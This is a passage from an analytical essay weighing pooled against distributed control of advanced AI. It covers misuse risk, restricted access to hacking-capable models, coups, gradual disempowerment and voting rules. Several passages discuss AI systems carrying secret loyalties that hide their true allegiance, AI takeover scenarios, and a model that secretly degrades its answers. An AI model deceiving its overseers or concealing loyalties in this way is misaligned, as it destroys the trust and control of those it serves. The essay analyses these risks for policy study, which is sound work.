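An early agreement is also hard to undo, and people would have to make it when they know least. In the 1990s, the Russian government gave every citizen a voucher for a share of the national wealth. Most people sold theirs almost immediately for very little, and a small group of insiders became extremely rich. Forethought therefore considers capping how much anyone can sign away, perhaps at 10% of their future resources, and letting a later review cancel deals that were clearly unwise at the time. States could agree for a limited time. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 allowed a review after 30 years, though an AI agreement with an expiry date might encourage both sides to race for a stronger position before it ended.

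Before the members of a pool know who will operate the machines, each has a reason to accept strict rules for inspection, release and the removal of operators, since another member could end up in control. Once one member is in control, it would have to give up an advantage to accept those rules. The members could agree on the rules first, including a date when the operators' authority ends unless the other members renew it, and decide how to use the pool when they know more.

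## Wide access, misuse and defence

Even if most owners of AI could settle their differences, a few might want to do harm. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom imagines a history in which nuclear weapons turned out to be easy to make. A real bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to produce. In Bostrom's scenario, anyone can make one with a battery, a metal object and some glass. Governments try to keep the method secret, but physicists rediscover it, and the materials are too common to confiscate. Among billions of people, some would destroy a city out of hatred, as part of an extortion plot or just to see what would happen.

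### When safety depends on the worst user

Bostrom hypothesises that continued technological development will eventually make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states cannot reliably stop people from preparing terrible crimes, no institution can reliably solve global coordination problems, and people's motives vary so widely that a few, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. He defines devastation as something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. He considers the hypothesis an open question, but thinks nobody should be confident that it is false.

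The ease of an attack matters less if each attack does limited damage. Bostrom imagines a team of five semi-skilled people who need a year to build one small nuclear bomb. Most cities would probably survive. If the same team could instead release a pathogen that kills billions, he expects civilisation would fall within a few years, because a single successful attack would be enough.

Suppose ten million people hold some AI capability, and each has a one in a hundred million chance per year of causing a catastrophe with it. If they act independently, the chance that at least one of them does so in a given year is 1 − (1 − 10⁻⁸)¹⁰'⁰⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰, or about 9.5%, even though nearly every holder is harmless. Defences that stop 99% of attempts cut this risk to about 0.1%.

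| Change to the example | Risk without defences | Risk if defences stop 99% of attempts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.5% | 0.1% |
| A billion holders | Over 99.9% | 9.5% |
| Each holder's chance is ten times lower | 1% | 0.01% |
| A catastrophe takes two successes in one year | 0.5% | 0.00005% |
| Ten years instead of one | 63% | 1% |

The safety of wide access depends heavily on the chance that any one holder will cause a catastrophe, which nobody has measured. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the "apocalyptic residual", people who would destroy civilisation even at high cost to themselves. At one in a million, ten million holders would include about ten such people. If each made one serious attempt a year, defences that stopped 99% of attempts would still leave a nearly 10% chance each year that at least one succeeded. But someone who wants to destroy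 a city may be unable to do it, even with good advice.

Bostrom expects that halving the number of would-be attackers would reduce the risk by only 5% or 10%, rather than by roughly half as in the example, because nobody knows how destructive the next technology will be. Devastation might take one attacker, a thousand or a million, and he treats each power of ten as about equally likely. Halving the number of attackers is a change of only 0.3 of a power of ten. The chance that there are enough attackers therefore falls by about 10 percentage points if the uncertainty covers three powers of ten, and by about 5 if it covers six.

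The figure for defences also assumes that they fail for one attacker at a time. An attacker who finds a way round them might publish it, and then everyone could use it. If there is a 10% chance each year that a published method makes the defences useless, the yearly risk rises from 0.1% to about 1%.

Restricting access has a similar weakness. If only a thousand people hold the capability and they are no more trustworthy than anyone else, the yearly risk is 0.001%. But a 1% chance each year that someone steals the capability and spreads it to ten million people raises the risk to about 0.1%, the same as under wide access with good defences. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic is limiting access to its latest AI model, Mythos*, recalls that in 2016 a group called the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools that many people believe the US National Security Agency had developed. Attackers later used some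 of the code in WannaCry, one of the most damaging cyberattacks in recent history.

Limiting the number of holders also does little about other dangers that Bostrom describes. If a new weapon lets a state escape retaliation by striking first, two rivals that fear each other are enough to cause a catastrophe. Restricting capability to several mutually hostile governments would not help, though a pool that included them all might.

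For the worst cases, Bostrom thinks the general remedy is policing that can stop almost anyone who begins to prepare an attack. He imagines everyone wearing a tag with cameras and microphones, and AI checking the recordings for suspicious activity. This would cost $140 per person a year, less than 1% of world output. People could then keep powerful tools, but whoever ran the surveillance would have enormous power over them. Bostrom mentions serious drawbacks but doesn't analyze them because they are already well known.

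### Resilience and plural AI

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology*, their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, that trying to keep AI in few hands makes society less safe. They favour resilience, the capacity to limit harm and keep functioning after a shock. They doubt that developers can build a model that nobody can misuse, because whether a request is harmful often depends on facts the model does not have. For example, a model asked to write a persuasive email may not know whether it is for marketing or fraud. Email filters, secure browsers and staff training can stop such fraud whether a person or an AI wrote the email.

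Narayanan and Kapoor also think that governments would need increasingly draconian measures to enforce restrictions as training gets cheaper. If those measures failed, a society that had relied on them would be poorly prepared. Restrictions also leave more applications dependent on the same few models, so a flaw in one model could expose all of them. Worms that targeted Microsoft Windows spread widely in the 2000s for a similar reason.

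They concede that some of their proposals, including open model releases and more competition between developers, would make a superintelligent AI harder to control. They recommend pursuing these cautiously and being ready to change course. Other measures, such as early warning systems and whistleblower protection, would help in either case.

The order in which technologies arrive also matters. Bostrom's principle of "differential technological development" is to slow down dangerous technologies and speed up protective ones, ideally so that each defence arrives before the threat. Vitalik Buterin's programme of defensive technology also aims to speed up protective technologies. Building defences is useful whether capability is pooled or distributed, but advocates of the two approaches disagree about what to do if the defences arrive late.

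The technologist and science fiction writer Ramez Naam (2026) argues in *Plural AI* for giving people broad access to many competing models. He compares AI to the printing press and the internet rather than to nuclear weapons, and he wants developers to use one another's AIs to check their own. He says that every technology has caused damage, but that the proposed remedies could themselves lead to totalitarianism. In a separate essay, he puts the burden of proof on those who want a single controlling AI, because he thinks the fear of runaway AI rests mostly on hypotheticals, while more than a century of history supports the fear of concentrated power. A reader replied that a diversity of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons would not make the world safer.

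Naam said that to change his mind, he would have to believe that "an AI model by itself could pose a material extinction risk". This is a more demanding test than Bostrom's. A model that helped a small group create a pathogen would not be acting by itself, and the pathogen could kill a billion people without threatening extinction. Naam's condition therefore excludes the case where the argument for restricting access is strongest. His comparison with the printing press is also weakest in that case, because societies had time to recover from the harm that dangerous books did.

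### Why software is easier to defend than people

The case for wide access is stronger for software than for biology. An AI that can find a flaw for an attacker can find the same flaw for the program's owner, who can write one fix and send it to millions of machines. Defending against a new disease takes longer, because researchers have to develop and test a vaccine, factories have to produce it, and health workers have to give it to one person at a time while the disease spreads.

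The best barriers in biology therefore come before an attack. Narayanan and Kapoor would put them where people buy materials and equipment, and they note that AI can help screen for dangerous genetic sequences. Bostrom suggests having a few closely monitored companies make DNA to order, instead of letting anyone buy a synthesis machine. This applies structured access to synthesis machines rather than to AI. It protects against attackers whether or not they use AI, but only as long as they need something the companies control.

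Narayanan and Kapoor argue that existing defences against bioterrorism will also work against bioterrorists who use AI, and that information about biological weapons is already widely available online. They are right that these defences may stop the same share of attempts as before. But if AI made serious attempts ten times as common, a defence that stopped 99% of them would let ten times as many through. In the earlier example, the yearly risk would rise from 0.1% to 1%. The risk therefore depends on how much AI increases the number of capable attackers, even if AI never helps them defeat a defence.

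In software, the main problem is that attackers move faster than defenders. Naam thinks defence will have the advantage in the long run but expects intrusions to get worse first, because attackers adopt new tools sooner. A report by three security organisations, which CyberScoop quotes, similarly concludes that organisations are "likely to be overwhelmed" in the near term by attackers who exploit flaws faster than defenders can fix them.

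The first results from Claude Mythos Preview, an AI model that Anthropic considered too dangerous for general release in April 2026, support this concern. By 22 May, Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws to 281 open-source projects, according to its public record (quoted on Openwall's security mailing list, 2026). It knew of fixes for 97 of them. The Cloud Security Alliance puts this at roughly 6% of the reported flaws and less than 1% of all the serious flaws the project had found. But Anthropic had announced the project only six weeks earlier, which left many maintainers little time to respond.

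Checking the findings also takes work. According to ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Reveals Claude Mythos AI Helped Discover More Than 10,000 Vulnerabilities*, the researchers had identified 6,202 apparently serious flaws in open-source software. Reviewers had confirmed 1,726 as real and rated 1,094 of those serious. A volunteer maintainer who receives a stream of such reports has to decide which to deal with first.

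Repairs can go much faster when the people using the AI also control the code. CyberScoop reports that users of Claude Security, a service based on the publicly available Claude Opus 4.8, fixed more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. This suggests that many defenders can benefit from wide access to a good model before they get the best one. It does not show that Opus 4.8, the weaker model, was better at security, since the flaws may have been easier to repair.

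A restricted release gives some defenders more time than others. Suppose attackers need one week to use a new model to exploit a software flaw, while a company needs 12 weeks to find the flaw and install a fix. If everyone gets the model at once, the company is exposed for 11 weeks. If the company gets it 26 weeks before the attackers do, it can finish in time. A similar company that has to wait for the public release is still exposed for 11 weeks, unless it uses software that someone else has already fixed. The best organisations to admit first are therefore those whose fixes protect many others.

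### Who got access to the most capable hacking models

Anthropic followed roughly this reasoning in *Project Glasswing* (2026), which announced on 7 April that Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft and five other partners would use Mythos Preview for defensive work. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free use and gave $4 million to open-source security groups.

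The company withheld the model from everyone else because the model could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. It found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. It also combined several flaws in the core of Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, to turn ordinary user access into complete control. The developers had fixed these flaws by the time of the announcement. Logan Graham, who leads Anthropic's team for testing such dangers, said in Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026) that the model could find "tens of thousands of vulnerabilities". Anthropic's last public model had found about 500 previously unknown flaws in open-source software.

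According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), the company and its partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by June. Anthropic was then admitting about 150 more organisations from more than 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements. The company estimated that, for most partners, a major attack on their code could affect more than 100 million people.

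These gains are substantial, though the figures come from the company that made the model. The gains are also small compared with the need. Anthropic thinks hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will probably require the most advanced tools, and by June it had admitted about 200 organisations. It could not simply release the model with safeguards, because it knew of no developer whose safeguards were good enough. Safeguards have to be strict enough to hinder attackers but not so strict that they obstruct defenders. In Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026), an Anthropic manager acknowledged that the restrictions on Claude Fable 5, a general-use model, might block some legitimate security work.

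OpenAI similarly vets security researchers and organisations before giving them its more capable models. In April it was planning to release a model like Mythos only to a small set of companies, through a programme called Trusted Access for Cyber. A defender turned away by one developer could apply to the other, but both could make the same mistakes, such as overlooking small, little-known organisations.

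Restrictions on customers also do not cover what developers do with their own systems. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July belonged to OpenAI, so vetting outsiders could not have prevented the attack. The restrictions do not cover open-weight models or the agents built on them either, and RAND argues that these need different rules from the ones for a handful of leading labs.

How much the restrictions achieve depends on what attackers can do without the best model. According to Nolan, the security firm AISLE found that freely available models could detect several of the flaws Anthropic had publicised. But AISLE gave those models the sections of code that contained the flaws, whereas Mythos Preview apparently searched whole programs. Charlie Eriksen of Aikido Security thinks smaller models can achieve comparable results, but only with more skilled users and better supporting tools.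 If so, withholding Mythos Preview did more to stop unskilled attackers than expert ones.

The protection was also temporary. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models of this class within six to 12 months, possibly without safeguards. Open-weight models trail the leaders by months, so the defenders who got early access had only months to prepare before similar models became widely available.

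### Objections to private gatekeepers

Some security experts and open-source developers told Nolan that the world would be safer if every defender could use Mythos. Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab objected that the public was relying on "a handful of private actors", though he did not say whether withholding Mythos was right. Organisations that wanted access had little choice but to ask Anthropic for it, and Axios reported that they spent two months lobbying the company.

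The computer scientist Andy Konwinski, in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, accepts that advanced AI could enable cyberattacks and biological weapons, but objects that a few companies now decide who can work at the frontier and which research they can do. He cites an Anthropic policy that could secretly weaken a model's answers when someone seemed to be using it to train a competing system. Anthropic reversed the policy after criticism, but Konwinski thinks the company should never have assumed the decision was its to make. He proposes a research commons with enough computing power and access to advanced models for scientists to work independently of the leading labs. This would widen access to research without necessarily publishing every dangerous model, although the commons would also have to decide whom to admit.

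Companies that control access to AI also have commercial interests. The software developer Armin Ronacher accepts that some restrictions may be defensible but points out that Anthropic has every financial incentive to limit what people do with its models. A company can present limits on both hacking and training competing models as safety measures, but only the limit on hacking follows from Bostrom's argument.

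Government involvement did not settle who should decide on access. Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* reports that in June, after Amazon told the White House about a way round the safeguards on Fable, the White House imposed export controls that barred all foreign nationals from using Fable and Mythos. Anthropic found the order so complicated to follow that it withdrew both models. The paper warns that governments could use such restrictions as political leverage over companies.

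The withdrawal also shows a drawback of structured access for the people it protects. A provider can cut off a hospital or a water company as quickly as it can cut off an attacker, for reasons unrelated to the customer's conduct. Defenders who depend on a controlled service therefore need a fallback. An older open-weight model could be one, even if it finds fewer flaws.

Anthropic later widened access again. Its *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* announced $35 million in credits for groups that help open-source maintainers secure their software, including by fixing known flaws. Since 6 October, security professionals with a paid plan or account have been able to apply for one of three levels of access, according to Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*. In April, Anthropic had suggested that an independent body with public and private members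 might eventually run large security projects of this kind. Such a body could bring restricted access closer to pooling if it also decided whom to admit, but in October applicants were still applying to Anthropic.

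## The risk that those who hold the capability take power

A company that vets applicants for access to its best model already has some power over them. The argument for pooling depends on the holders of a far more capable system not using it to take more power.

### Why rulers have needed other people

Even dictators depend on soldiers, officials and workers who can refuse to cooperate. Martin Wolf, chief economics commentator at the Financial Times, says in *Martin Wolf on Democratic Capitalism After Trump* that industrial capitalism spread power because it relied on educated workers who could organise. He thinks this basis for shared power has been weakening, and that new technologies, including AI, make it harder for people to organise politically.

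Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* that AI could remove the need for other people's cooperation in seizing power once it surpasses top human experts in fields such as strategy, weapons development and hacking. A leader could then replace staff with AI systems that obey only that leader. The danger is greatest in the armed forces, where competition with other states may push commanders to adopt autonomous weapons without adequate safeguards. Strikes would achieve little if AI could do the strikers' work, and a new ruler could eventually replace even the people who had supported the coup.

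Suppose a plot needs the help of 1,000 people, and each has a 1% chance of exposing it. If they decide independently, the chance that nobody exposes it is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.004%. If AI does most of the work and only 20 people need to know, the chance is about 82%. In practice, soldiers and officials watch one another, so they may all refuse or all go along, but a smaller plot still leaves fewer people in a position to stop it.

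Davidson and colleagues also worry about AI systems with secret loyalties, which would appear to serve the law and the public while advancing one person's interests. They think leaders of AI projects pose the greatest risk of this. A chief executive whose staff were already loyal AIs could, without any other human knowing, tell them to build a hidden loyalty into the next generation, which would then design its own successors. Developers can copy a model many times, so copies of a few compromised systems could make up a whole workforce.

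A small group could also gain power simply by having sole access to the strongest models. In an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Rose Hadshar said that checks and balances evolved over centuries to work at human speed, and that a group with a vast AI workforce might bypass them. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) illustrates the problem with a version of twentieth-century history that runs ten times faster. In it, the Cuban Missile Crisis lasts 31 hours, and Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. Courts and legislatures, which are usually slower than presidents, would have even more trouble keeping up.

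Those who hold the capability could take power without a visible coup. In one scenario discussed on the 80,000 Hours podcast, Americans keep voting and getting richer, and the candidate who promises the most material benefits wins. Meanwhile, a few oligarchs decide foreign policy and investment and shape what everyone else reads and believes.

### One Western project or several

Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) is the most detailed comparison of merging AI projects with keeping them separate. "Western" here mostly means American. To create a single project, the US government would either merge the existing ones or shut down all but the leader. The comparison covers racing, security against theft and concentration of power.

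A merger would end the race between Western companies, although teams inside the project might still compete. But regulation could also slow the companies down, and rivals sometimes compete to look safer or to expose each other's faults. The effect on China is harder to predict. The United States might gain a longer lead by combining its computing power, which would give it more time to pause at the critical moment. But China might respond by merging its own projects, and a large American bureaucracy might be slow. Politicians who had created the project to beat China might also find it hard to justify a pause.

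A single project would have fewer systems to protect and could draw on the government's best security. It would also be a more valuable target, so it might attract more serious attacks sooner. Forethought expects merging projects to improve security against less capable thieves more than against China, which has the resources to steal models and would have a stronger motive to do so.

The clearest risk of pooling capability in a single project is concentration of power. Without competitors, fewer outsiders would have both the expertise to detect wrongdoing and a reason to report it. The project would have less need to sell its best systems, so everyone else would have weaker AI. It would also work more closely with the government, so each would be less able to restrain the other. The government could require the project to let other companies sell access to its models, or forbid it to lobby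 or invest in the media. But Forethought points out that such limits would be "a matter of policy, not competitive survival", and therefore easier to abandon.

Forethought's best guess is that merging projects would probably be harmful because of this concentration, but it calls the question very unclear and its analysis a rough research note. It thinks how well projects are designed matters more than how many there are.

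One commenter on the note argued that each extra project adds another chance of building a catastrophic system, just as each extra holder of a model adds another chance of a wrongful release. If four projects each carried an independent 10% risk, the chance that at least one would build such a system would be about 34%. That chance would be lower if the projects tended to fail together, and the other three projects might be able to contain a single bad system.

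Another commenter objected that several projects are only as secure as the weakest one. Forethought had expected the US government to be able and willing to secure them all, but the evidence so far is discouraging. In December 2026, Wiblin wrote in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* that the Chinese government may well already be stealing American models. According to *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (2026), Christiano thinks that if a leading lab built a very powerful system and delayed deploying it for safety, someone would quite likely steal or leak it. These are reasons to improve security before building such systems, but they favour a merger only if the government could protect one project and not several.

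The strongest objection is about how likely AI is to escape human control, because if AI takes over, it will hardly matter which humans were supposed to be in charge. Forethought put the risk of catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10% and admitted that a higher figure could change its verdict. Christiano (2026), in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, puts the chance of an AI takeover at roughly 50% if developers go as fast as they can.

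An example with invented numbers shows how much depends on this figure. Suppose the chance of an AI takeover is *m* with several projects, and merging them into one would cut it by a fifth. Suppose also that, if AI stays under control, the chance that a group of people seizes power is 5% with several projects and 15% with one. The chance of either disaster is then *m* + 0.05(1 − *m*) with several projects and 0.8*m* + 0.15(1 − 0.8*m*) with one.

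| Chance of AI takeover with several projects | Total risk, several projects | Total risk, one project |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 14.5% | 21.8% |
| 37% | 40% | 40% |
| 50% | 52.5% | 49% |

A merger is therefore safer only when *m* is above about 37%. If merging halved the chance of an AI takeover, the threshold would fall to about 19%, and if merging had no effect on that chance, it would never be safer. Forethought expects the effect on takeover risk to be small because China would speed up. Christiano's estimate doesn't specifically support a merger either, because he wants development to slow down, which several projects could do under common rules.

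Some commenters thought a merger would slow progress, because large organisations with no competitors innovate less. A slowdown would delay the benefits of AI, but it would be an advantage to anyone who shares Christiano's fears. The people who design a project also don't get to choose who runs it, and another commenter doubted that the current US government would appoint a competent head.

Fear of losing control could make people too willing to accept a merger. *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered* (Wheatley, 2026) reports an interview in which Altman worried that people frightened by the risks would trade away "a lot of liberty for safety". Altman runs one of the few companies that already control such systems and has an interest in avoiding regulation, but the danger he describes is real. *All Watched Over*, an essay by an AI safety researcher, raises a similar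 concern about plans to concentrate power now and share it later. It compares them to bloody revolutions, which often end in authoritarian rule.

### What the estimates measure

*Paths to extreme power concentration* (nonplus, 2026) estimates a roughly 23% chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling humanity's future. The estimate assumes that superintelligence arrives this century and that alignment is solved, so that AI systems do what the people controlling them intend. If there is a 50% chance that both conditions hold, the chance that they hold and fewer than 25 people end up in control is about 12%.

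Most of the risk involves a head of government. The two largest routes are an autocracy that overtakes the democracies in AI, and an elected leader who teams up with a leading AI company. Routes in which a company leader acts without a head of government add up to only about 8%, because the company's own government could see the threat and stop it.

*How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world* (2025), by AI forecasters, calls it "all-too-plausible" that a chief executive could become dictator. In an earlier scenario by the same forecasters, the government partly nationalised AI in time, and the chief executive became one of several members of an oversight committee. They thought even that committee concentrated power too much. Pooling capability could easily lead to a similar concentration of power.

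The estimates by nonplus have wide ranges and combine gut feeling with a simple model whose inputs are also gut feelings. Breaking the problem into routes helps readers see where they disagree, but the total is no more reliable than the guesses behind it.

The 23% estimate is also an average over possible futures, some with a pool and some without, so it isn't the chance that the holders of a pool would seize power. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the world pools its AI. A 50% risk with a pool and a 20% risk without one would average 23% (0.1 × 50 + 0.9 × 20). So would a 5% risk with a pool and a 25% risk without one (0.1 × 5 + 0.9 × 25), but in this second case pooling would be much safer. The estimate therefore can't be compared with the break-even chance of seizure calculated earlier, about 18%.

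The individual routes to a takeover are more useful here than the total risk. A national pool run jointly by a government and the leading companies would bring together the people involved in one of the two largest routes. A pool among several democracies would make it harder for one elected leader to take over, and might also help those democracies stay ahead of an autocracy.

### Whether distributed capability stays distributed

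Defenders of pooling can reply that distribution only postpones the problem, because some owners will grow faster than others until a few control nearly everything. By some measures, power is still widely spread. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* notes that no country earns more than a quarter of world GDP and no company earns as much as 1%. But according to The Insider's *The rich get richer*, the dozen richest Americans together had more than $2 trillion in early 2026, about four times what the richest dozen had in 2020. Much of that growth comes from rising share prices, which can fall, and a large fortune does not by itself give control over AI.

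Computing power could concentrate in a similar way. The personal computer spread because machines became small and cheap, but the best AI systems keep getting larger and more expensive. *All Watched Over* warns that this trend may make concentration the "default path", but argues that people can choose otherwise.

Suppose one owner starts with 1% of the world's computing power and increases it by 50% a year, while everyone else's grows by 20%. The owner would have about 9% of the total after 10 years, 22% after 15, and just over half after 21. A yearly tax of 20% on the owner's computing power would cancel the advantage by reducing its growth to 20% a year (1.5 × 0.8 = 1.2). Everyone else has about two decades to impose the tax, but the longer they wait, the better the owner can resist it. The Insider argues that the very rich already weaken such measures by buying media outlets and influencing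 elections.

The time available could be much shorter if AI improves itself. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* says that a leading project's advantage would depend on how fast progress is, how long it lasts and how far the project can continue without outside suppliers. The paper cannot rule out progress that is very fast, very sustained and confined to one project.

If distributed capability gradually ends up with a few owners anyway, the choice may be between concentration under agreed rules and concentration without any. That helps the case for pooling, provided the rules bind the holders. But gradual concentration gives people time to notice who is pulling ahead and form a coalition against them, while a pool concentrates the capability from the start.

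### Losing influence without a coup

People could also lose control even if no single owner of AI becomes dominant. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that economies, states and cultures have served human interests largely because they needed human participation. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. As AI becomes a cheaper and better substitute for people in nearly every role, these institutions lose their reasons to keep people well off. Managers and officials who keep relying on humans lose out to those who switch to AI.

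People might vote to protect their jobs and incomes. But companies that profit from replacing workers would use their growing wealth to influence politicians and public opinion, and the resulting policies would make those companies even richer. A government that got most of its revenue from taxes on AI profits would also depend less on its citizens. Kulveit and colleagues think humans could permanently lose influence this way, even if no AI plotted to take power.

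This problem arises whether capability is pooled or distributed. Distributed owners would feel the strongest competitive pressure to replace staff with AI, because anyone who kept slower human staff would fall behind. A pool with no rivals could choose to keep people involved, but its managers would need the public less and less, so they would have less incentive to maintain their goodwill toward it.

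The argument's weakest step is the inference that people will lose power as they become less useful. Retired people do little paid work, yet in many democracies they have considerable political influence and secure incomes. They may be a poor guide, though, because they live among workers who expect to retire one day, and a society in which nobody works has no such workers. *All Watched Over* objects that an economy is ultimately about what humans value, so market forces don't simply compel people to hand over control. This is true while humans do the buying, but it is less reassuring if AI-run companies mostly trade with each other, or if states fear losing a war to a rival that has automated more.

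AI may also strengthen citizens. Page (2026), in *AI and democracy*, suggests that voters could use AI agents to check politicians' claims against the evidence and their past statements, which now takes time and expertise. He also describes a darker scenario, resembling Orwell's *1984*, in which the state uses AI to watch for dissent. Better-informed voters can remove a bad government only if it still has to obey election results.

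Some of the handover to AI might be voluntary. According to *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*, Axios reported in November 2026 that executives elsewhere in the industry objected to a view, which they considered common at Anthropic, that humanity should surrender some decisions to superintelligent AI. Amodei denied holding this view and said that legitimate democratic processes should govern AI. *Being Against Handoverism* quotes an OpenAI employee who thinks organisations end up giving more of themselves over to AI whatever their original goal. The essay rejects a handover but argues that, apart from not building superintelligence, the known alternatives are worse or unstable. If all the members of a pool let AI make their decisions, the pool would still follow its procedure on paper.

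### What would keep the checks in place

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that some safeguards are feasible only before AI progress accelerates. Davidson and colleagues want AI projects to adopt rules against misuse, check their systems for secret loyalties and share the best models with several parties. Anyone who held the capability and wanted power would try to drop all of these safeguards, so someone else must be able to enforce each one.

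A developer can train a model to refuse to help anyone seize power illegally, including the developer's own chief executive. If the rules are public, users can test whether the model they receive follows them, but they can't test a copy that whoever holds the model has retrained and runs in private. Someone outside the holder's control therefore has to inspect every copy in use, or at least control the computers on which a private copy could run.

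A dispute in 2026 showed how hard it can be to defend such rules against a powerful customer. Reason's *How to Make Sure AI Doesn't Spy on Us* (2026) recounts that Anthropic refused to sign a contract unless the Pentagon promised not to use the company's technology for autonomous killer robots or domestic mass surveillance. The Pentagon called Anthropic a "supply chain threat", a label that would have forced major firms such as Amazon, Google and Nvidia to stop doing business with it. Anthropic sued, and by May the two sides were in court and in private negotiations. Stead and Hobbs call the dispute a warning shot in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*.

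Anthropic could resist because it was a separate company with access to independent courts. A project inside the government would have had less of both protections. But Emil Michael, a senior defence official, objected that the Pentagon depended on one provider that wanted to impose its own policy preferences during operations. His objection had some force, because Anthropic is unelected and could forbid uses of its AI that the public wants, as well as surveillance.

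Davidson and colleagues recommend that governments buy AI for critical systems from several independent providers, so that a hidden loyalty in one provider's AI could not compromise every system. Governments would also depend less on any one company's preferences. But a leader planning to abuse the technology could then choose whichever provider set the fewest limits. Legal limits on the government's use of AI from any provider would close that gap, if the courts could enforce them.

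An auditor looking for a secret loyalty has to find behaviour that the system's makers designed it to hide, so the auditor needs deep access and the right to return. If audits are voluntary, whoever holds the capability can end them when they become inconvenient. The White House accord of September 2026 illustrates this weakness, since it names no public authority to receive the audit reports or impose penalties, according to *The AI "owners" are in and out of control* (Görgen, 2026).

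Congress could make audits compulsory, but Trump opposes binding AI rules and could veto them. Wiblin calculates that overriding a veto would take 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House. After the November elections, Democrats will have 56 senators and at least 250 representatives. If they all voted to override, they would still need 11 Republican senators and up to 40 Republican representatives. Wiblin sees signs that whistleblower protection and compulsory incident reports might attract that much support. Whistleblowers are useful only while humans do enough of the work to see what is happening, so they will become less useful as a project automates its work.

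Rival projects are the check on a capability holder that depends least on the holder's cooperation. The holder can cancel an audit or rewrite a rule, but it can't simply shut down a competitor. Rivals gain customers by exposing the holder's misconduct, and they can offer their own systems to its opponents. Naam argues that several companies with closed models are much less risky than one, and that open models reduce the danger further. However, more rivals also mean more racing and more places where a dangerous system might escape.

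Rivals can't check the leading company's power if they fall too far behind. Forethought suggests requiring that company to sell its competitors the parameters of models trained with a tenth of the effective compute used for its best model. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* estimated that effective training compute grows more than tenfold a year, so this rule would limit the lead to about a year at most. If progress became ten times faster, the limit would be about five weeks. But only a government could enforce the rule, and it might not want to if the head of government had an arrangement with the company. Competitors could also merge or collude.

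A pool could require several members to approve any major use of its AI. This protects against one bad member, but the members may share an interest in excluding everyone else. The requirement also fails if the operator can run the machines without the members' approval. *Multipolar AI is Underrated* describes encrypted models whose answers can be read only with a secret key. Members could in principle divide such a key among themselves, though this kind of encryption is not yet practical for large AI systems.

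Amodei says that a single government could abuse AI as easily as a single company, and suggests oversight by a combination of elected governments. This oversight would bind the operators only if each government had something the others could not easily take or replace. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* recommends spreading data centres and the essential parts of the chip supply chain across democratic countries. If one country housed the data centres and others made the replacement chips, a member that seized the data centres could run the AI for a while but would struggle to maintain or expand them. The others would have to agree to withhold supplies, and do so before the AI helped that member build its own factories.

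## Counting votes and adding up preferences

Even operators who never abuse a pool need instructions, and the people they answer to will disagree about how to use it. The fifth premise of the argument for pooling is that an acceptable procedure can turn those disagreements into decisions.

In *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence* (2020), Seth Baum argues that society has no single set of values for such a procedure to discover. The result depends on three choices that someone must make beforehand: whose values count (standing), how to find out what those people value (measurement) and how to combine their answers (aggregation). Designers can't leave these choices to a vote, because they would first have to decide who votes and how. Women in the United States, for example, got the vote when men voted to give it to them.

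Deciding who should have standing is difficult because many of the people a decision affects can't take part in it. About a quarter of the world's population is under 15, and future generations may vastly outnumber everyone alive today. A self-driving car that learns how fast to drive from its passengers doesn't account for everyone else who suffers from its pollution. Giving AI systems votes would create another problem, since anyone could multiply an AI's votes by copying it.

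The way researchers measure preferences can change the result, even when the same people take part. Baum cites a review of 41 studies of how people weigh the future against the present. The discount rates ranged from −6%, which makes future gains worth more than present ones, to infinity, which makes future gains worthless. Much of the variation seems to come from how researchers measured the rates. Similarly, an environmentalist who likes driving fast may express one preference in a questionnaire and show another when driving.

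Microsoft's chatbot Tay shows the harm that careless aggregation can do. It learned from the Twitter users who talked to it, so a vocal minority taught it to be obscene by messaging it repeatedly. Giving each person one vote might have worked better.

### One budget and three uses

Suppose 100 people share a pool and must spend its computing budget on medical research (A), clean energy (B) or education (C). Each person scores the three uses from 0 to 10.

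| People | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 10 | 0 | 6 |
| 35 | 0 | 10 | 7 |
| 20 | 0 | 4 | 10 |

The winner depends on how they count.

| Rule | A | B | C | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality: votes for each person's favourite | 45 | 35 | 20 | A |
| Borda count: 2 points for a first place, 1 for a second | 90 | 90 | 120 | C |
| Pairwise majority: head-to-head contests won | 0 | 1 | 2 | C |
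| Summed scores | 450 | 430 | 715 | C |

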